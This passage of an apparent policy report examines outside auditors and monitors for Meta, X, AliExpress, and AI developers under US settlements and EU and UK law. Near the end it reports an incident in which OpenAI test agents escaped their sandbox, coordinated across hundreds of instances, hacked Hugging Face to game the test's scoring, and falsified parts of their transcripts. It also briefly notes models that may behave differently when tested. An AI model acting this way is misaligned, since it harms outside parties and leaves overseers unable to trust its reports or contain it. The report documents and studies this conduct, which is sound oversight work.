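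Users' true ages are also hard to establish for a test. Meta could use people who have shown identification, but they may differ from those who haven't, and 12-year-olds are too young to have a driving licence. The size of the sample matters too. If an auditor tests 400 accounts known to belong to teenagers and the model misses 40, the measured error is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 13%, so the test would not show whether Meta had met a ceiling of 9%. A sample of 10,000 with the same error rate would narrow the range to roughly 9.4–10.6% and show that Meta had exceeded the ceiling.

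An auditor with power over the metrics can deal with these questions before the results come in, when neither side knows which answer will suit it. However, the auditor's advice on some of the product terms does not bind Meta. The auditor might be able to insist that Meta measure an error properly, but not to tell it how to reduce that error. This seems sensible for engineering choices, which Meta understands better. It is less satisfactory if Meta rejects the advice and the problem continues, because the states would then have to show that Meta had broken a term of the agreement, and ignoring advice would not in itself be a breach.

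### Ten years of duties and five of auditing

The agreement took effect on August 27, 2026, the day after the judge signed it. PPC Land (2026) reports that this started a six-month period for the product changes, ending in late February 2027, and a ten-year period for payments of up to $17.2 billion. The auditor's first final report and the start of Meta's corrections have separate deadlines, but the auditor may report earlier. If it found, for example, that the night-time block was failing for a large group of users, it would have good reason to report early, because teenagers would otherwise go without the protection while it finished examining everything else.

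Meta's duties last ten years, but the auditor serves for about five. If the five years ran from the effective date, they would end in August 2031, and nobody outside Meta would routinely check its compliance between then and August 2036. RealPage's judgment has a similar but shorter gap.

There is a case for having the auditor at the start, when Meta is building the systems and the parties know least about how to measure them. By 2031 the states should have agreed metrics and several years of results to compare with Meta's later figures. But an age model needs repeated checks because people change how they use the apps and Meta will retrain or replace its models. A model that passed in 2030 might miss far more teenagers in 2034, and the states would have to detect the decline from Meta's own figures, complaints or outside research.

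### The monitor New Mexico asked for

New Mexico took its own case against Meta to trial. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. A second trial, without a jury, followed in May. Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares) and what Meta should do about it.

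The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wanted a court to appoint a child safety monitor. Meta would pay for the monitor, who would oversee compliance, vet complaints and publish reports, according to KANW's *New Mexico Attorney General to propose mandated child safety protections* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in April that the monitor would serve for at least five years, have access to Meta's internal systems and receive confidential reports from employees.

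Meta's lawyers called the proposal unprecedented. Biedscheid replied that he was "obviously well aware" of this and wanted to know what was workable (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta presses state witnesses on scope of New Mexico's proposed monitorship*). Courts have appointed monitors before, but the New Mexico proposal would have one monitor cover an unusually wide range of subjects, from age checks to reports of child abuse.

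A Meta compliance executive testified on May 15 that a monitor would only slow the development of new child safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). That could well happen if Meta needed the monitor's permission before each launch. It is less likely if the monitor examines features after their release, although answering questions would still take up engineers' time. The claim calls for some caution because the monitor would have supervised the witness's own employer. Three months later Meta accepted an outside auditor in its settlement with the other states. The testimony may still have been sincere, since Meta helps to choose that auditor and was getting an end to the states' claims in return.

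On the first day of the trial, Biedscheid said he was unlikely to agree to become "a one-person legislature, judge and executive branch enforcer", KANW (2026) reported. As the trial closed, he repeated that it was not his role to create a "new governmental mechanism", according to News From The States.

### Why the judge refused

Biedscheid decided the case on August 6, in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. He also ordered many changes to Facebook and Instagram for the next five years, but refused to appoint a monitor.

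His main reason was that the state had not said clearly enough what the monitor would check or by what standard. He used Meta's own analogy, in which its platforms are a factory and the harm to children is the pollution. A monitor would normally measure the pollution and report whether the level was satisfactory. The state's monitor, he wrote, would also decide which pollutants to test for, how much of each was acceptable and whether to make the factory produce something else. He added that the order covered so many subjects that one monitor was unlikely to be helpful in all of them.

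The first reason is a strong objection to imposing a monitor on an unwilling company. Meta would have been bound by standards that did not yet exist, written by someone who was neither a judge nor an elected official. The objection is weaker against the auditor in the multistate settlement, because Meta consented to that auditor's role. The agreement itself also sets limits on age-estimation errors, so the auditor mainly has to settle how to measure them.

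The second reason is weaker because a monitor can hire specialists, as Joseph Smith did for the mortgage settlement, or a court can appoint a group with different skills, as in the Google case. Biedscheid could also have limited a monitor to the few subjects that needed technical expertise. He left open the possibility of appointing a monitor or special master (an expert who helps a court with a specific task) to deal with a particular requirement if the parties keep returning to court over it.

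### How anyone will know whether Meta complies in New Mexico

The order has Meta, rather than a monitor, report on its progress by June 30 and December 31 each year, and Meta must file these reports in the court record. Unless an appeal pauses the five-year period, Meta will file ten reports, the first due by December 31, 2026. Either side can ask for a hearing about a report, and the state can seek penalties or further orders if Meta falls short.

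The state may delegate compliance review to any agency or outside body, and Biedscheid acknowledged that some of the work might need experts from outside New Mexico. But unlike the multistate auditor, those experts have no right under the order to Meta's internal data, systems or staff. The order also does not require Meta to pay them. The fund includes $9 million for implementation and evaluation, but that is for managing how the fund is spent.

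Biedscheid said he had tried to write "objective, identifiable requirements" so that the state could enforce the order without a monitor. He succeeded with some of them more than others:

| Requirement | How firm it is | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined for each user under 18 | Exact number | Usage records and reliable ages |
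| No push notifications to under-18s at night or during school hours | Exact hours, with exceptions for urgent alerts and messages from connections | Notification records or test accounts |
| A person reviews every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours | Exact deadline | Time-stamped records |
| No recommending a minor's account to an adult who is not connected to it | Complete ban | Recommendation records or test accounts |
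| No romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors | Complete ban, but "romantic" needs interpretation | Test conversations and a sample of real ones |
| Detection of new child sexual abuse material improves by at least 5% | A number without a defined measure | Meta's detection records and an estimate of what it missed |
| Age-estimation models keep improving | No number | Error rates on accounts with known ages |

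Outsiders could test several of these with their own accounts. For example, a researcher could set up an adult account and see whether Instagram recommends any minors to it. Such a test can prove that Meta broke the rule, but not that Meta followed it for everyone else. Internal records are much better for checking that. According to a 2019 Meta document that the state produced at trial, 26% of the people that Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Outsiders couldn't have calculated that figure, because they didn't know which accounts Meta suspected of grooming.

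Of the order's rules, the one on chatbots most directly concerns generative AI. It bars minors from romantic or sexualised exchanges with Meta's chatbots and bars adults from using them to simulate such exchanges with a minor. Biedscheid had little patience with Meta's surprise that teenagers had used the chatbots in unintended ways, because Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers got around its age checks. The order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" these conversations but does not require any particular tests. A conventional safety test would have people or another AI model try many ways of getting a forbidden reply and count how often they succeeded. If they succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, Meta would have failed to meet the literal requirement, and the state would have to decide whether that was worth taking to court.

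An auditor with power over the metrics could have helped with the 5% target. The state had asked for a detection rate of 99%. Biedscheid instead gave Meta 30 days to report its current rate to the state and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of such material in the United States. Meta must then improve on that rate by at least 5% over the five years. The order does not specify whether this means 5% of the starting rate or five percentage points, so a starting rate of 60% could mean a target of 63% or 65%. A more fundamental problem is that the detection rate is the share of all such material that Meta finds, and Meta has to estimate the total because it can't count what it hasn't found. It could do this by having people search a random sample of posts, for instance. Since Meta works out the starting rate itself, a mistake in it would affect the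 comparison for the full five years.

The table omits algorithms that recommend content because Biedscheid ordered no changes to their design. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He did ban recommending minors to unconnected adults, which restricts one result of the algorithms but not how Meta builds them.

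The order does preserve one source of independent evidence by requiring Meta to keep its Content Library and related tools open to qualified researchers. University research oversight boards, not Meta, decide who is qualified and which methods are appropriate. Researchers may notice problems that Meta's reports omit, but they choose their own questions and have no duty to check whether Meta is complying.

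### Estimating the age of children under 13

Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe for adolescents, yet his order on it is much looser than the multistate settlement. Meta must use "reasonable best efforts" to develop a dedicated model for detecting under-13s within two years. When its systems predict that a user is under 13, it must ask for proof of age and mark the account for deletion if the user doesn't provide it within 30 days. If Meta believes that someone is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat that person as under 18 until they prove otherwise. The order sets no maximum error rate. The judge took these measures from Meta's own proposals and called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

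Biedscheid felt constrained by the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A model needs examples of young children's accounts to learn to recognise them, and the law limits the use of those examples. Early in 2026 the FTC announced that in certain cases it would not enforce the law against companies that collect data to determine a user's age. Biedscheid noted that this policy gives companies no rights and that the agency could change it, and he concluded that he could not order Meta to collect such data. He was also reluctant to make signing up harder at one company when teenagers could move to its competitors, over which he had no authority.

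The states that settled could bargain for terms that Biedscheid could not order. ComplexDiscovery points out that their attorneys general released their child-privacy claims over the data that Meta's under-13 model needs. This removes part of the legal risk that might have held Meta back and makes it more reasonable to demand a low error rate. The release does not bind the FTC, which was not a party. But the states have given up a way to object to Meta's use of that data, even if the model works poorly.

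### Critics and defenders of the auditor

Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key element of the multistate settlement, though no one thinks the provision is perfect. According to Swift, the states negotiated an enforcement tool that New Mexico failed to get in court. The California Attorney General also stresses the auditor's "expansive access" and its right to take concerns to the states.

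Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the multistate settlement was weaker than New Mexico's order. Which is stronger depends on the provision. New Mexico's limit is 90 hours a month, or three hours a day in a 30-day month, whereas the settlement's limit is two hours a day, according to PPC Land. New Mexico's duties last five years and the settlement's last ten. The settlement also has clearly stronger outside checks, because New Mexico's order relies on reports that Meta writes about itself. An advantage of New Mexico's order is that Meta must file those reports in court, while the public will see only summaries of the settlement auditor's work.

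Other critics focus less on the auditor than on what the settlement doesn't address. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) credits years of pressure from families, advocates and attorneys general, but calls for more action on the "abusive underlying data practices" that it blames for the harm. An auditor can't do much about that objection, because it can check whether Meta meets an error limit or blocks its apps at night, but can't change the terms if Meta complies with all of them and teenagers are no better off.

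## European and British regulators: experts chosen by the authority

In most of the American cases, the company picked its own assessor or could block a candidate. Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom let regulators appoint an assessor or approve the company's choice, often without first proving that the company broke the law.

### The AI Act's power to evaluate a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office. *Article 92*, the Commission's online text of the relevant provision, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it has already gathered is not enough. It can also investigate "systemic risks" from the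 most capable models, particularly after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues a formal alert. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Suppose the panel warns that a new model is unusually helpful to people planning cyberattacks. After consulting the Board, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its own tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request for access that gives the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The provider must give them access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software connect to it, or through other technical means, including access to source code.

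The detailed rules allow much more than the black-box access an API normally gives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lists access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. With the last of these, an expert could alter the model's activations to find out whether it was refusing a dangerous request only because it had detected that it was being tested. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more.

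Two other terms are meant to stop a provider from frustrating an evaluation. The Commission may set minimum speeds and volumes, since experts who need to run 100,000 test conversations could not finish in a reasonable time if the provider allowed only ten an hour. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, because the provider could use those logs to work out what the Commission suspects, and perhaps train the model to pass. Under Meta's 2026 settlement with the states, by contrast, the auditor's requests go through a Meta employee.

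The experts won't always get all of this, because each request must suit the aims of the evaluation. For some questions, the Commission may request only API access.

### Who the experts are and how the provider can respond

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, directly from the scientific panel, or through a procedure under the EU's general budget rules. The provider does not nominate anyone. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing rules require the provider to pay the experts, so the Commission presumably pays them.

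Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This leaves the Commission a lot of discretion, but a strict ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, since developers are obvious clients for that skill.

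Earlier appointments by the Commission count as well, presumably because an expert who depends on the regulator for repeat work might hesitate to disappoint it. X's accusation that the FTC pressured Ernst & Young concerned a similar risk. The expert must stay independent throughout the appointment, but the rules set no waiting period before the provider can hire the expert afterwards. American guidelines for monitors require at least a year.

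A provider that doubts an expert's independence or competence can object in writing. The Commission may then end the appointment only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. It may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who does not protect confidential information properly.

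The provider gets a formal chance to answer the results later, if the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission then sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It must also hand over the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts redacted. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who agree to keep the contents secret can see most of the remaining file. This process lets the provider challenge a badly designed test, but it might also reveal some of the test questions, which the Commission's experts could then not safely reuse on the same model.

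The Commission, not the experts, decides whether to fine the company. In an urgent case, for example when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can temporarily keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach. An expert's findings could supply that evidence. By contrast, under the FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta, the assessor's finding alone would have been enough to delay a product.

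Article 92 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Article 92*, a page in an online guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The implementing rules entered into force eight days later. It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power. Neither Article 92 nor the rules require the Commission to announce a request for access or publish an expert's report, so an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing.

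### Three kinds of outside assessor under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and it places extra duties on the very large ones. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. This includes risks from their recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The Act provides for outside assessors in three articles:

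| | Article 37 | Article 72 | Article 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | At least once a year, to every very large platform and search engine | When the Commission wants help in monitoring a company | After the Commission decides that a company has broken one of the extra duties |
| Who chooses the assessor | The company | The Commission | The company, in an action plan that the Commission must approve |
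| What the assessor examines | Whether the company meets its duties under the Act | Whatever the Commission needs help with | Whether the company has carried out the other measures in its plan |

The Article 37 audit is a general duty, not an ordered assessment, but an Article 75 audit has to follow the same rules on the auditor's independence and the contents of the report.

Of the three powers, Article 72 is the closest to the AI Act's. Prighter, a compliance company, reproduces its text in *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Commission can order a company to open its databases and algorithms and explain them. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors, or borrow specialists from national authorities, to help it check compliance. Article 72 is much shorter than the AI Act's implementing rules. It does not mention model weights or logging, or set out how to judge an expert's independence.

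### X changes its auditor

The Commission's rules for the yearly audits require the platform itself to verify that its auditor is capable and independent, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains. X's first two audits show how much can depend on which auditor the platform chooses.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that among the auditors of the first 19 platforms and search engines, only FTI Consulting reached negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising. X also told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never provided it.

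X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was already investigating the same subjects and might interpret the law differently. For the next audit, X hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group. The group advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating.

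BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025. BDO sought "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. Of 75 requirements, it rated 51 "positive" or "positive with comments". For another 14, X had no occasion to use its procedures during the period, so BDO checked only their design. It gave no opinion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. These included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which FTI had found X was breaching.

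The "negative" label on BDO's overall opinion is misleading, because the firm had not found that X was failing. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten missing conclusions. It argued that it could not identify every risk it needed to test because it could not see the documents behind the Commission's investigation. That argument seems weak for the systemic risk duties, since an auditor can ask X for its risk assessments and check whether they cover what the law requires, as FTI had done the year before.

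Albert thinks that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and that they withdraw where another layer of scrutiny would help most. He acknowledges that the DSA lets platforms change auditors and that some other EU laws require companies to rotate theirs. Changing auditors therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but X could predict that BDO would say less.

BDO's description of X's responsibilities resembles the arrangement in Facebook's early assessments. X interpreted the requirements and developed benchmarks "as needed", and BDO then examined X's compliance. Albert found the same problem across the first round of audits. Most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, and let the platform decide what a good assessment would contain.

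Across all the platforms, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls this a steady improvement. Some platforms may well have improved, but part of the fall in negative opinions could come from changes like X's, because an auditor who gives no opinion on a duty does not report a failure.

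### Grok

Grok is an AI chatbot that X has built into its platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or show them in sexualised positions. On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended an earlier investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems.

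Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the case as still open on December 3. She found that X had published three yearly risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's own service or a related system.

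An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own procedure could easily miss such an omission. BDO's audit does not address it, because the audit ended before the scandal and gave no opinion on X's risk assessments. An expert appointed under Article 72 would be in a better position, since the Commission could tell the expert to start with Grok and order X to explain how Grok works. The public record does not show whether the Commission has appointed anyone.

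### Audits after a breach

Article 75 applies once the Commission has decided that a very large platform broke one of its extra duties. The company must write an action plan that commits it to an independent audit and names the auditors, their method and the timing. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, has a month to give its opinion. The Commission then has a month to decide whether the plan is good enough. It must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, according to Prighter's text of the article, but does not have to follow it.

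X was the first company to go through this process. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly because X's public database of advertisements was inadequate and researchers could not get the data the law entitles them to. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for those two problems, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

In its opinion of June 15, 2026, the Board considered X's proposed changes partly adequate but the audit measures insufficient, so it judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), does not name the auditor or explain what the Board thought was wrong with the audit measures, so it is hard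 to judge whether the clarifications solved the problem.

X has six months to make the changes and must then submit the audit, so the results will probably arrive more than a year after the fine. X must carry out all the auditor's recommendations, whereas it could reject FTI's. The Commission can impose further penalties if it concludes from the audit or other evidence that X has not done enough. X is trying to overturn the fine with US government support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

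This audit will not examine Grok or X's recommender systems. The Commission's two cases against the shopping platform AliExpress come closer to an assessment of an algorithm. In 2025 AliExpress avoided a finding of breach on several subjects by making binding commitments, some of them about the transparency of its recommender system and users' options to personalise it. Any breach of the commitments counts as a breach of the DSA. AliExpress reports regularly to an independent "Monitoring Trustee", who reports to the Commission once a year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The trustee therefore starts from the company's own account, and it is not clear who appoints the trustee or how much independent testing the job involves.

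The second case ended in July 2026, when the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk that people would sell illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products on its site. The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* reports that the failures in its assessment concerned staffing, flawed measurements and the effects of its recommender and advertising systems.

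These are among the extra duties of very large platforms, so Article 75 requires AliExpress to commit to an independent audit of its corrections. That audit could be the first under the article to cover a recommender system. A useful audit would test how often the system promotes products that AliExpress should have removed, but AliExpress could propose a method that only checks whether the company has rewritten its risk assessment. The Commission would have to notice this when it reviews the plan.

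TikTok would face the same requirement for an action plan and an audit if a final decision found that it broke its risk duties. In November 2026 the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because the recommendation algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

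### Skilled persons in British finance

The UK has much more practice with ordered assessments than the EU, though mainly of banks, insurers and investment firms. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can commission a report on a firm from an outside expert called a "skilled person". The FCA can do this when it has concerns about the firm or wants further analysis, so it does not need to prove a violation first.

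The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint a skilled person. The firm can propose a candidate and, once the FCA approves, sign the contract. Or the FCA can hire the skilled person directly, usually from a panel of firms it has already vetted, after considering their ability, resources and conflicts of interest. In either case, the FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. The review is meant to give the FCA an independent view, even when the firm holds the contract.

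The FCA usually lets the firm under review choose the skilled person. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it commissioned 31 reviews in that financial year and appointed the reviewer itself in only five. From April to June 2026 it commissioned eight more and appointed none of the reviewers. Only 11 reviewing firms shared the 31 reviews, so a firm under review has few experienced candidates to choose from, and those candidates may also want its ordinary consulting business.

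The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three of these, all of insurance businesses, cost £624,784 in total, or about £208,000 each, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 therefore averaged about £2.9 million.

The FCA classed twelve of the 31 reviews as financial crime, eight as controls and risk management, and only one as technology and information management. It does not report whether any of them examined an AI system. A review of a bank's defences against money laundering could well include the software that flags suspicious payments, but the published categories are too broad to show this.

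### Skilled persons for online platforms

Section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives a similar power to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom can use it to identify or assess a possible failure to meet the Act's main duties, such as those on illegal content and children's safety. If a company may be at risk of failing, Ofcom can also use it to understand that risk and how to reduce it. For example, Ofcom could use the power to examine a recommender system that shows videos about self-harm to 13-year-olds.

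Ofcom can appoint the skilled person itself or order the company to appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. The report goes to Ofcom. The company pays the skilled person directly, and a court can enforce the debt if the company doesn't pay.

The Act requires the company to give "all such assistance" as the skilled person reasonably needs, without listing source code, training data or model weights. This could cover everything on the Commission's list, but the company can more easily dispute what is reasonable. The duty to help also extends further than in the other regimes here, binding the company's current and former workers, its contractors and other internet companies. Such a duty might have helped Ernst & Young after Twitter's privacy and security executives resigned.

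In one situation, Ofcom must appoint a skilled person itself. Section 122 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires it to obtain a skilled person's report before it issues a notice requiring a service to deal with terrorism or child sexual abuse content. The report advises Ofcom on whether to issue the notice and what to demand. The expert thus helps to write the order, whereas most American assessors start work after an order's terms are settled. An expert who had tested a company's detection software could warn Ofcom if a proposed requirement was technically impossible or too vague to check.

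Ofcom has had the section 104 power since January 2024, but there seems to be no public report of an appointment under it, for an AI system or anything else.

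## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: an outside investigation without an order

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI gave outside investigators access within weeks of the incident, without an order from a regulator or court. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can choose the experts and set their access, but here the investigators had to negotiate it with the company. METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on August 26, 2026.

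### The terms

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

The agreement of July 29 limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

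METR had publicly proposed a much wider investigation for incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. It was given a narrower first stage at OpenAI, which also did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

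OpenAI also chose the period METR examined, June 26 to July 13. METR did not examine the agents' compromise of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, because it happened after July 13.

METR could not query the main model, an experimental one that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, METR could have replayed the situation with small changes, such as telling an agent plainly that the target belonged to a real company, and checked whether it still attacked. Instead, METR could study only what the agents had already done. It also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset.

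OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

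METR could at least tell readers how much this mattered. It states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This is more useful than the blacked-out pages of Protiviti's report on Facebook, which left readers to guess whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a serious failing.

METR also says that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers could not learn of this pressure from any redaction clause. METR had no fee to lose but could still lose its access, and an assessor paid by the company has a similar reason for caution.

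### What METR could establish

The first visit was supposed to be the only one. METR pointed out gaps in its data, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more:

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Limit on AI analysis |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285, which OpenAI had selected | 40 million tokens a minute |
| August 5–6 | The same selection | 180 million tokens a minute |
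| August 15–16 | An overlapping set of 1,196, for about 1,300 in all | 400 million tokens a minute |

OpenAI picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents that did something else. The later set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

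To test whether the evidence was complete, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR believes it saw a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. Guidehouse had no comparable way to check Meta's impression counts. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so METR's check would not have detected a record missing from both.

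This evidence was enough to answer most of the seven questions in detail. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could fool the scoring software. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser motive. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat and found each other in the process.

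The agents cooperated extensively. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Many agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scoring software would read them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were obvious experiments, and METR found no case of an agent using the technique to hide something important.

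These findings depended on the raw transcripts, which OpenAI had no legal duty to show METR. A review of OpenAI's written policies could not have produced them.

### What METR could not rule out

The attempts at falsification made the evidence less certain. OpenAI copied the messages after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them, so the agents may have been able to delete or edit some. METR thinks this is unlikely but could not rule it out. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it handed over. METR noticed no sign of redaction, but the attestation is still an assertion by OpenAI's management.

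The volume of material was a larger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and it described one plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

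METR did not catch the model lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. It also says that three people could not have studied so much material in six days without AI. Both points seem right. More time would have helped METR detect any lies, as would a second analysis by an unrelated model, perhaps one with downloadable weights run on OpenAI's computers so that the transcripts stayed there.

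OpenAI published its own report on the incident. METR did not see it in advance and had agreed not to check its claims. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI has since told reporters that it "commissioned and published a separate independent report". METR examined only how the agents behaved, but readers could easily take this statement to mean that an outsider had approved the company's account and its fixes.

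### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also assessed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix safety problems in each new model. In May 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about this danger and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how people inside the company used its models. METR thought the results were little evidence of the overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

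Anthropic based much of its case on evidence it did not publish, including the full survey, internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold the evidence.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work.

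The reason is plausible, since details of what makes research faster would interest competitors. Still, withholding them leaves the public with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence that mattered most. The FTC received Protiviti's full report on Facebook because its order required it, but no order gave a regulator the same right to METR's evidence.

### OpenAI's next invitation

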